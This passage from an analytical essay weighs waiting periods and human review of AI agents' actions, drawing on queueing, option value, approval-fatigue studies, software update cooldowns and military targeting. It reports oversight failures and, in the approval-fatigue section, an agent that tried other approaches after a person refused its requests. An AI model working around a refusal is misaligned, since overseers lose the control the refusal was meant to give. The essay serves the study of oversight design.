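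Reviewers need some slack even below that point, because requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Under *SARC*'s assumptions about this variation, the three reviewers in the example would take almost two hours on average to get to a request if 105 arrived each working day, 39 minutes if 100 did, and about two minutes if 60 did. The wait has to cover both this delay and the examination. If nobody can review an action while it is still reversible, *SARC* requires the system to refuse it. With 200 holds a day, the system would refuse 92 actions, about 91 of which were right.

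Reviewers can therefore catch more mistakes when the company holds fewer actions. Suppose 1% of the 200 actions, or two a day, are wrong, and reviewers recognise every mistake they examine. If they pick 108 held actions at random, they catch 1.08 mistakes a day on average. If the company instead holds only the 100 actions it rates riskiest, and these contain 80% of the mistakes, reviewers have time to check them all and catch 1.6 a day on average. The change helps as long as the 100 held actions contain more than 54% of the mistakes.

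The company could get the same benefit by holding all 200 and having the reviewers start with the riskiest. That would also leave time for someone else, such as a customer, to object to the other actions. But it would delay 100 more actions a day, and the extra requests might cause approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that fatigue can make the second less safe. In its results, safety was highest when the system sent people only some of the actions.

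*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which sending people selected cases improved detection by about 15% over checking everything, with false alarms on 1% of harmless actions under both methods. This modest improvement depends on choosing the right cases, and people don't fully agree on which those are. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So b, the chance that an action is wrong, partly depends on who is judging.

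*Queue & AI* (2026) models which AI-written drafts a team should review. The reviewer should examine a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds a threshold. That threshold should be lower when a missed error would do more harm or when review is better at finding errors, and higher when the queue is long, because each minute spent on one draft delays the others. A busy team following this rule leaves more drafts unchecked, which is reasonable for ordinary office work, but a company might prefer to slow its agents down when their actions are consequential.

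That is one of the remedies in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Adding delay helps with a temporary rush, but a permanent overload needs one of the other two. The paper also suggests planting known mistakes among the real requests to see whether reviewers catch them. A company that also recorded how long each one took to catch could estimate r and set its wait accordingly.

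### Waiting for new information

In the model, a mistake is already present in the request, and a careful person could find it. But sometimes nobody can know whether an action is wrong until later, when more information arrives. In 1974, economists studying the destruction of natural areas worked out the value of waiting for such information, which many now call quasi-option value, or simply option value.

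Suppose a company is thinking of destroying the encryption key to an old archive. There is a 90% chance that nobody will need the archive, in which case destroying the key saves $20,000. There is a 10% chance that a court will demand the records, in which case the company loses $100,000. Destroying the key now gains $8,000 on average, so it is worth doing by a simple calculation.

But suppose the court will announce its decision in a week, and keeping the key until then costs $500. If the company waits, it can destroy the key if the records turn out to be unnecessary and keep it otherwise. That gains $17,500 on average, before the cost of waiting. The option value is $10,000, which is the expected loss that the company can now avoid. Subtracting the $500 leaves a net benefit of $9,500.

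Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that people who replace an uncertain outcome with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the example, the average gain of $8,000 doesn't reflect that the company will soon know which of the two outcomes it faces.

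Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision is irreversible and new information could arrive. If the company had a spare copy of the archive and could restore it for $2,000, the option value would be only $200, less than the cost of waiting. There would be no option value if the court were never going to announce anything. OECD's *Quasi-option value* says there is "nothing to be gained by delay" when nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

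Information that arrives on a known date also affects how long the wait should be. The court decides on the seventh day, so a six-day wait would cost the company about $430 and the company would learn nothing. It should wait the full week or not at all.

Option value does not always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that option value can be positive even when the net benefit of waiting is negative, and that confusing the two had led another economist to dispute the original result. If keeping the key for the week cost $12,000, the option value would still be $10,000, but the company should destroy the key immediately. Few estimates exist of how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits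 right.

Waiting also fails when people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for at least some drilling. Gans (2024) makes a similar argument about society's use of AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. When harms come to light only through use, his model generally favours adopting AI sooner if people can reverse that use. If they can't, the best choice may be to adopt a little and watch what happens.

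The same reasoning applies to the online shop that wants to delete 40,000 old accounts. Holding the whole list for a day may reveal nothing, because customers don't know they are on it. The shop could instead delete 400 accounts and then wait. If each of those customers had a 1% chance of trying to log in that day, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would find their account missing. If the shop used soft deletion for those 400, it could restore them.

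## Whether people judge better when made to wait

In the model of the best wait, waiting was only a chance to examine an action. Waiting may also change how carefully people think. A company that wants only the examination can end a hold as soon as a competent reviewer has decided. But if waiting improves judgement, the company might make the reviewer wait even when they feel ready.

Suppose that at 10:05 a reviewer opens the online shop's request to delete 40,000 accounts. If only examining the request improves the decision, an approval at 10:15 is as good as one the next morning. If time itself helps, the shop could ask the reviewer to wait overnight, or grey out the "approve" button for 30 seconds. The experiments on AI advice mostly use waits of seconds, so they provide better evidence about the 30-second delay than the overnight one.

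### Delaying an AI's advice

Software is usually expected to respond as fast as possible, but Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, suggested that a delay might be worthwhile when an algorithm advises on something as serious as parole. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports online and in-person experiments in which people did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from a fast or a slow algorithm. When the algorithm was slow, people followed good advice more and bad advice "somewhat less". Some told interviewers that they had spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. They could do this because anyone can make an estimate from a picture, but a reviewer who doesn't understand an agent's command has no judgment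 of their own to compare it with, however long they wait.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had one of three designs meant to make them think first: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, a button they had to click to see it, or a request to choose an answer first and revise it after seeing the advice. Another group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

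When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three slower designs. The averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.66). The share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64% to 48% (an effect size of 0.36). But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

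The slower designs made no difference to accuracy across all the questions, including those where the AI was right (57% correct against 56%). People probably rejected a little more of the AI's good advice as well as more of its bad advice. For a company holding an agent's actions, that would mean more needless cancellations.

These results pool the three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, but that doesn't show that the 30-second wait worked as well as the other two. People also waited before seeing the advice, and could use that time to look at the meal and form an opinion. A reviewer of a held action normally sees the agent's proposal first. To copy the experiment, the shop would have to show its reviewer the account records and ask which ones to delete before revealing the agent's list.

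The pause in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) was closer to a hold, because it came after the AI's advice. Whenever a user's trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, the user had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before making a final decision. These pauses reduced over-reliance on the AI and made final decisions more accurate. They also interrupted only people at particular risk of trusting too much. A system that paused every request would mostly interrupt people who were already paying attention, and they might learn to stop paying attention during the wait.

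Longer thought doesn't always help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Nobody forced them to wait, and people worried about a mistake may spend the extra time convincing themselves that the advice is right. The result is still a bad sign for waiting periods, because every consequential action has high stakes.

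### Time compared with engagement

If a wait helps because people think during it, a system could require the thinking instead of the wait. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches. The 398 participants each wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. They then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without any AI help. Four of the passages either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support.

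One group wrote the essay without AI, and another could ask a chatbot to write text for them at any point. The other two groups began with a chatbot that only coached them. In the engagement group, the chatbot's writing mode unlocked once the participant's draft contained a position and an argument for it. In the time group, each participant's writing mode unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for one member of the engagement group, regardless of what the participant had written.

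| Average result | Writing mode from the start | Engagement group | Time group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Time spent judging the passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 20.3 minutes |
| Errors that people noticed and classified correctly | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Correct classifications among the errors noticed | 78% | 90% | 84% |

The engagement group judged the passages about three minutes faster than the time group (an effect size of 0.30) but was no more accurate. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and none of the planned comparisons showed a significant difference. The engagement group correctly classified 90% of the errors it noticed, against 84% for the time group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A reviewer of a held action mainly has to notice errors, and neither kind of delay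 clearly improved that.

Delay alone may have had a different benefit, which was to reduce how much AI text people copied. The time group copied about as little as the engagement group, and both copied much less than people who had the writing mode from the start. But both groups received coaching while they waited, which could also explain the difference.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Su and colleagues recruited the time group later, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Of its 94 members, 34 submitted their essays without ever getting the writing mode, 14 of them because of a faulty timer. Of the 60 who did get it, 16 still had an empty page when it unlocked. They may have been reading or thinking, but a system that measures only time cannot detect that.

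Waiting can also change what people think of the AI. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did three short tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each answer. The same model wrote all the answers. The delay had no detectable effect on how often people sent prompts, edited them or copied the answers. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful (6.1 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 2 seconds did (5.8). People who waited 9 seconds also rated the answers as slightly more useful than those who waited 2 seconds did.

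Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five mentioned using the time themselves, for example to reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people caught mistakes, so their experiment can't show that waiting harms judgement. It does suggest that a reviewer may assume an action has had careful scrutiny just because the system has held it for 24 hours. The notice should therefore state whether anyone has examined the action yet.

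By contrast, an earlier study by Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020), found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. People may expect a calculation to be instant and a piece of writing to take some effort, in which case a delay would lower their opinion of the calculation and raise their opinion of the writing. The time an answer takes is still poor evidence of whether it is right.

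### Approval fatigue

In most of these experiments, people made no more than a few dozen decisions. People who supervise agents may face hundreds of requests in a working session, and they start to click through them as approval fatigue sets in.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

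An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

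Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, so an engineer responsible for a live database might be more careful than they were. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If reviewers are anywhere near this inattentive, a wait is worth much less. In the original example, reviewers could recognise every wrong action given enough time, and the best wait was 7.8 hours, with a net gain of about $9,000 per action. If they could recognise only 13.6% of wrong actions, the best wait would be 3.8 hours and the net gain about $780. At 5%, the net gain would be about $120.

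Experienced people also approve AI actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about the most incidents. The researchers recruited the developers through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

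Some users give up on reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

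A waiting period would help with the first problem if it stayed on when users switched off the requests, because they would still have time to recover their files. It would do little for the second, because a reviewer can look at an uninformative command for an hour and still not know which files it will delete.

Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group left the decisions to an AI reviewer. A third group set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

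The group with rules had to answer 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group that decided everything, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which difference caused the result, but the result weakens the case for holding fewer actions. Holding fewer gives an overloaded team more time for each review, but reviewers still have to use that time to examine the actions.

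Fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A company that relaxed its rules because its staff had approved the last 500 requests could be relying on approvals of requests that nobody read. One person interviewed for the study had refused several requests, and each time the agent tried another approach. A hold has the same weakness if the agent can respond to a cancellation by using a different command to get the same result.

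A waiting period changes how inattention does harm. A tired reviewer at an approval gate clicks "approve", but when an action goes ahead after a hold unless someone objects, a tired reviewer lets it through by doing nothing. The wait does relieve time pressure, because nobody has to answer within seconds to keep the agent working. Reviewers could examine the day's requests in one batch when they are rested.

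### Whether overseeing wears people down

People can recover from fatigue by resting, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also gradually erodes the skills needed for oversight. They summarize this as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person needs to know how to do a task to judge an agent's work on it, but people get less practice when the agent does the task, and newcomers may never learn it at all. Because the agent handles the routine cases, people step in mainly for rare and difficult ones, which they are least prepared to handle. The researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

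Mitchell and colleagues think that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI system has done well. If tired reviewers approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals would favour agents that write such summaries, and later reviewers would have less information to judge by.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. The second objection is that better explanations and logs might solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that reading an explanation takes the same attention that the reviewer is running out of.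 The third is that better-trained agents will not need so much oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that training on the preferences of worn-down reviewers is unlikely to produce it.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from people's own accounts. A study that followed the same people over months of reviewing agents' work would provide stronger evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

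Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. All the main agents received updates during those months, and if they improved, approving more and commenting less may have been reasonable.

Their most useful finding for waiting periods is that the median delay between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, yet the code got fewer comments. This is probably because the code spent most of that time in a queue. A company that judged its reviews by how long each action was on hold would have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more thorough.

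Most of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest require people to do something while time passes. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, answer a question about what evidence would change their mind, or regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Some of this would fit into a hold. The shop's reviewer could estimate how many accounts are old enough to delete before seeing the agent's figure of 40,000. If the reviewer's estimate were 4,000, they would have good reason to look further.

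### Waiting periods for guns and purchases

No published study appears to have measured how mandatory waits affect people's decisions about AI agents' actions in everyday use. Mandatory waits have a longer history in law, where researchers have measured their effects on millions of people.

Several American states make handgun buyers wait, often for a few days, before collecting the gun. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared states as their laws changed between 1970 and 2014, and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller fall in gun suicides, of about 3%, and no clear change in homicides. The evidence that waiting prevents some suicides is therefore fairly consistent, but the effect on homicides is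 less certain.

The likely explanation is that a violent or suicidal impulse passes before the buyer has the gun. This explanation doesn't apply to an AI agent, which has no such impulse. An agent that asks to delete the wrong database on Monday will probably ask again on Tuesday unless someone gives it new information. The comparison works better when a person is behind the action. An angry employee might tell an agent to wipe a shared drive, or a caller posing as the chief executive might frighten a manager into ordering an urgent payment. A day later, the employee or the manager may have reconsidered.

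Handgun waiting periods also have a helpful default. The buyer has to return to the shop to collect the gun, so a buyer whose impulse has passed can stay away without cancelling anything. A hold on an AI's action has the same default if the action lapses without confirmation.

Consumer law usually has the opposite default. Under a US Federal Trade Commission rule, people who buy from a door-to-door salesperson generally have three business days to cancel, but the sale stands if they do nothing. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must offer such rights and found that customers rarely use them.

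The right may be valuable even though few customers use it, since most may be happy with what they bought, and salespeople may put less pressure on customers who can change their minds. But a customer who regrets a purchase has to remember the deadline, find out how to cancel and admit to a mistake, all within three days. Someone reviewing an agent's action doesn't have to admit to a mistake of their own, but they may care less because it isn't their money. If reviewers object as rarely as these customers cancel, a hold after which actions execute by default will delay every action and stop very few. Requiring confirmation would stop actions that everyone forgot about, but not those that a tired reviewer approved without reading.

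## Settings where waiting causes harm

A wait can do damage even when reviewers use it well, for example when the action is worthless after a deadline. Some armoured vehicles carry systems such as Trophy, which detect an incoming rocket and destroy it within milliseconds. If Trophy had to wait five seconds for a person to object, the rocket would hit first. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum wait for AI-assisted weapons but exempts systems like Trophy.

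In other cases, harm builds up while the remedy is delayed. In December 2025, developers learned of a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that let an attacker run code on a site's server without logging in. The security company Rapid7 (2025) urged readers to install the fix outside their normal schedule, before attacks became widespread. But some projects had set their installer, pnpm, to refuse any release less than 24 hours old. codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes exempting React and three related packages while keeping the wait for everything else. Each hour of waiting left a site open to attack, and a review was unlikely to find anything wrong with the fix, so the best wait was close to zero.

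Facts can also go out of date during a wait. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites press reports in which US officials confirm American involvement, and which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. These reports don't mention a waiting period, but any wait makes the facts behind a decision older unless someone checks them again before the strike.

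An opponent who knows about the wait can plan around it. Socket, a software security company, reports the objection that attackers who hide malicious code in an update can keep it inactive until the waiting period is over. Some attackers are patient enough to do this. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, in which the attackers ran a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust before planting a backdoor. A few more days would have made little difference to them. Attackers can also exploit a delay in installing a fix. Once the fix is public, they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and anyone who waits three days to update stays vulnerable for that time.

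Finally, people switch off a rule that gets in their way. pnpm's wait broke some automated builds because pnpm rejected versions that were too new and didn't fall back on older ones. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* compares the workarounds. Exempting packages one at a time takes continuing effort but keeps most of the protection, which is lost entirely with the easier option of setting the wait to zero. Tanaka and colleagues studied 135 popular projects that had added a wait to a different tool, and found that few gave it up for good. On six occasions, maintainers removed the wait because it seemed to be blocking updates or because the tool didn't support it, but they later restored it in five of those cases.

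### Waiting before installing software updates

Most software includes packages, which are pieces of code published on public registries for others to use. Many projects use a program that can find a new version of a package within minutes and propose installing it, and attackers exploit this by publishing malicious versions. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes an attack in September 2025, when someone stole the login of the maintainer of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. People download these packages more than two billion times a week. The attacker's versions redirected cryptocurrency payments and stayed up for about two hours before the registry removed them.

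Dependabot, GitHub's update program, now waits by default until a release is three days old before proposing it. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced this change on 14 July. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately.

There is fairly good evidence for waiting, but not for three days in particular. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which several of the poisoned versions disappeared within hours. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of update tools, the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. Datadog Security Labs thinks even a one-day wait would have stopped the poisoned versions of Axios, another popular package. These reviews cover only attacks that someone noticed, so they probably undercount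 malicious code that stays dormant. GitHub accepts that a short wait does little against such code.

Waiting also relies on other people to find the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls waiting "our best defense right now", in the hope that someone else will spot an attack. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would run a new release in that time. Waiting would still be useful, because researchers and automated scanners can examine a release without installing it. But past detection times come from a period when many people installed updates immediately.

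Before GitHub introduced the default, users had to choose a wait themselves. Of the 1,462 popular projects that Tanaka and colleagues examined, 135 did so between July 2025 and April 2026, and the most common choice was seven days. That isn't good evidence that seven days is best, because at least 43 of the projects added the wait after a security checker recommended it, and one such checker, zizmor, by default flags any wait shorter than seven days.

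The tools differ in how they let an urgent fix through, as the table shows. It draws on *package managers need to cool down*.

| Tool | Length of the wait | How an urgent fix avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Three days unless the project changes it | Security updates skip the wait |
| npm, pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | Adjustable | The project lists packages that are exempt |
| Bundler (Ruby) | Adjustable | The user sets the wait to zero for one command |
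| Hex (Elixir) | Adjustable | The wait ends if the version in use has a published security warning |
| Cargo (Rust), in test versions | Adjustable | The user names the exact version, and Cargo records the choice |
| VS Code extensions | Two hours for automatic updates | Manual updates skip the wait, as do extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI |

An automatic exemption works only if someone has labelled the release as a security fix or published a warning about the flaw. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that fix waits like any ordinary release. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software security for coding agents, objects that waits keep projects on out-of-date packages with known flaws for longer. The objection applies to unannounced fixes and to tools that leave the exemption to the user, but much less to Dependabot's security updates.

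### Faster attacks in autumn 2026

How long a fix can safely wait depends on how soon attackers use the flaw. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that AI is shortening that time. Britain's NCSC became more worried over the autumn. On 3 November it warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly found flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later it said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December the agency wanted organisations to install fixes within hours.

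A wait of several days clearly conflicts with that advice, at least for security fixes, and may also conflict with the law. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer action on the rest. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four of the order's criteria. An agency that held such a fix for three days would use up the whole deadline before starting to install it.

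Still, the autumn attacks are weaker evidence against waiting than they might seem. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples of weaknesses that AI can find in minutes were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, and installing updates sooner would not normally fix either. Many organisations are also slow to fix flaws for other reasons. Paubox, an email security company, gives a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers are known to be using. Three more days would matter little to an organisation that slow, but a great deal to one that normally installs fixes the same day.

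A wait of a day to a week is reasonable for ordinary updates. For a published security fix, however, the risk of leaving the flaw open is usually greater than the risk that the fix is poisoned, and the difference grows as attacks get faster.

### Five seconds before a lethal attack

ARI wants at least five seconds to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons but sets no minimum time, so an operator can comply after barely glancing at the screen. ARI's rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms, such as ships and aircraft, when the decision is not time-critical. Commanders could waive the wait for operational need or lengthen it where there were many civilians.

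ARI chose five seconds as a point between limits found in two kinds of research. In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, those with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. In research on telling friend from foe in combat, delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

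Neither limit transfers well to targeting. A driver who looks up needs to understand what is on the road, whereas an officer may have to work out who is inside a building. In the combat research the information was late, so a wait during which the screen keeps updating might do less harm. ARI also cites the accidental shootdown of a British Tornado jet by an American Patriot missile battery in the 2003 Iraq war. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. That may well have been more than five seconds, and the operator still didn't prevent the mistake. ARI acknowledges that its rule might not have prevented it either.

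The main objection to a delay is that it gives up tempo, the advantage of acting faster than an opponent. ARI agrees that if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed, a five-second wait would put American forces at a disadvantage. It replies that those forces already cope with slow data links, and that fast air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave a supervisor a few seconds to intervene.

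The point about data links is unconvincing, because a slow network gives the operator no extra time to think and the five seconds would add to the network delay. The comparison with air defence is better, but ARI puts those systems' windows in the "low single-digit seconds", so some of them might need an exemption or a waiver.

### The Maven strikes

The harm from a five-second wait depends on the kind of attack. It could decide an exchange of fire between two ships, but it would hardly affect a planned bombing campaign. In Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps manage strikes. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help, or about one every 86 seconds. Waiting five seconds for each of 1,000 targets in turn would have added 83 minutes in total, and much less if several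 waits had run at once.

The 86-second average is the length of the day divided by the number of targets, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Fifty teams working in parallel all day could each have spent 72 minutes on every target they handled. Planners may also have approved some targets weeks before the war. But the average would be the same if one officer had approved hundreds of targets in a minute without opening the files. Only records of when each recommendation appeared, who examined it and what they checked could show how each target was reviewed.

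Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. O'Connor's article gives no measurements of that time. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, worries more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because without those checks nobody can tell whether the tools help. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

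Feldstein also doubts that tempo was worth as much as American leaders believed. Strikes hit 13,000 targets within a month, and by July the US commander had reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. A five-second wait would have done very little harm in a campaign like that, but probably very little good either. A reviewer can't discover in five seconds that the intelligence about a building is out of date, and in a planned strike five seconds may pass anyway before anyone opens the file. The rule would be most useful in faster encounters, where an operator with a moment to take in the screen might see that an aircraft is friendly.

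### Reducing the harm without abolishing the wait

An organisation can authorise some actions in advance, within limits, so that they need no waiting period. For example, Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC advises switching on suppliers' automatic updates. The owner agrees once, and later fixes install without another decision. An online shop could let its agent install a fix immediately if a published security warning names that exact version and the shop's automated tests pass. Any other update would wait as usual.

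The shop can no longer judge each case, so if its limits are too loose, a bad action goes through without review. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips the wait for extensions from a few trusted publishers, but the malicious versions of chalk also came from a trusted maintainer's account. Limiting what an action can do is safer than relying on a list of approved requesters.

Another approach is to take a reversible measure first and leave the riskier one on hold. After the React flaw became public, the hosting company Vercel added firewall rules to help protect its customers' sites. In an automated message reproduced by SemanticDiff, Vercel warned customers that they still had to upgrade for complete protection. A firewall rule gives a site's owner time to test the upgrade, but it may miss some attacks, block legitimate visitors, or make the owner feel safe enough to put off the upgrade.

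Waits can also be shorter for urgent classes of action. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, moves new packages from its unstable edition to its testing edition after 2 to 10 days, depending partly on urgency. CISA's order also sets deadlines according to risk. Paubox reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. An organisation with similar figures could keep a waiting period for most updates and still install the urgent ones on time.

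Setting different waits for different classes of request makes the rule harder to run, and it gives anyone who wants a shorter wait a reason to call a request urgent. Tanaka and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the settings they examined used different waits for major, minor and small updates. Several projects started with separate waits and later replaced them with a single one.

Expedited release is for unforeseen emergencies. It does the least damage when it covers one action and leaves a record. Cargo's method does both, because the user chooses a single version and Cargo records it. In pnpm, an exemption for React also covers every later release, including a compromised one, until someone removes the exemption. codenote therefore includes a step to reset the exemption list after the emergency.

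Any expedited release weakens the protection against manufactured urgency, and thieves exploited one in the attack on Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. ARI's waiver has a similar weakness because commanders in combat can nearly always point to an operational need. Unless each waiver expired and someone reviewed it afterwards, the five-second minimum could become optional.

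## The case for letting an emergency stop skip the wait

An expedited release is risky because it lets someone carry out an action without the usual review. An emergency stop that skips the waiting period also takes effect without review, but all it does is halt a system. The argument for exempting it runs as follows:

1. A faulty system does more harm the longer it runs.
2. Stopping a system usually leaves more options open than letting it continue.
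3. A stop gives nobody the power to do something new.
4. People can deliberate after a stop instead of before it.
5. An emergency stop should therefore take effect as soon as someone gives the command, and any waiting should come before the restart.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and each is false for some systems. Claim 3 follows from the definition of an emergency stop, so it holds only if engineers build a stop that fits the definition.

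### Where each claim can fail

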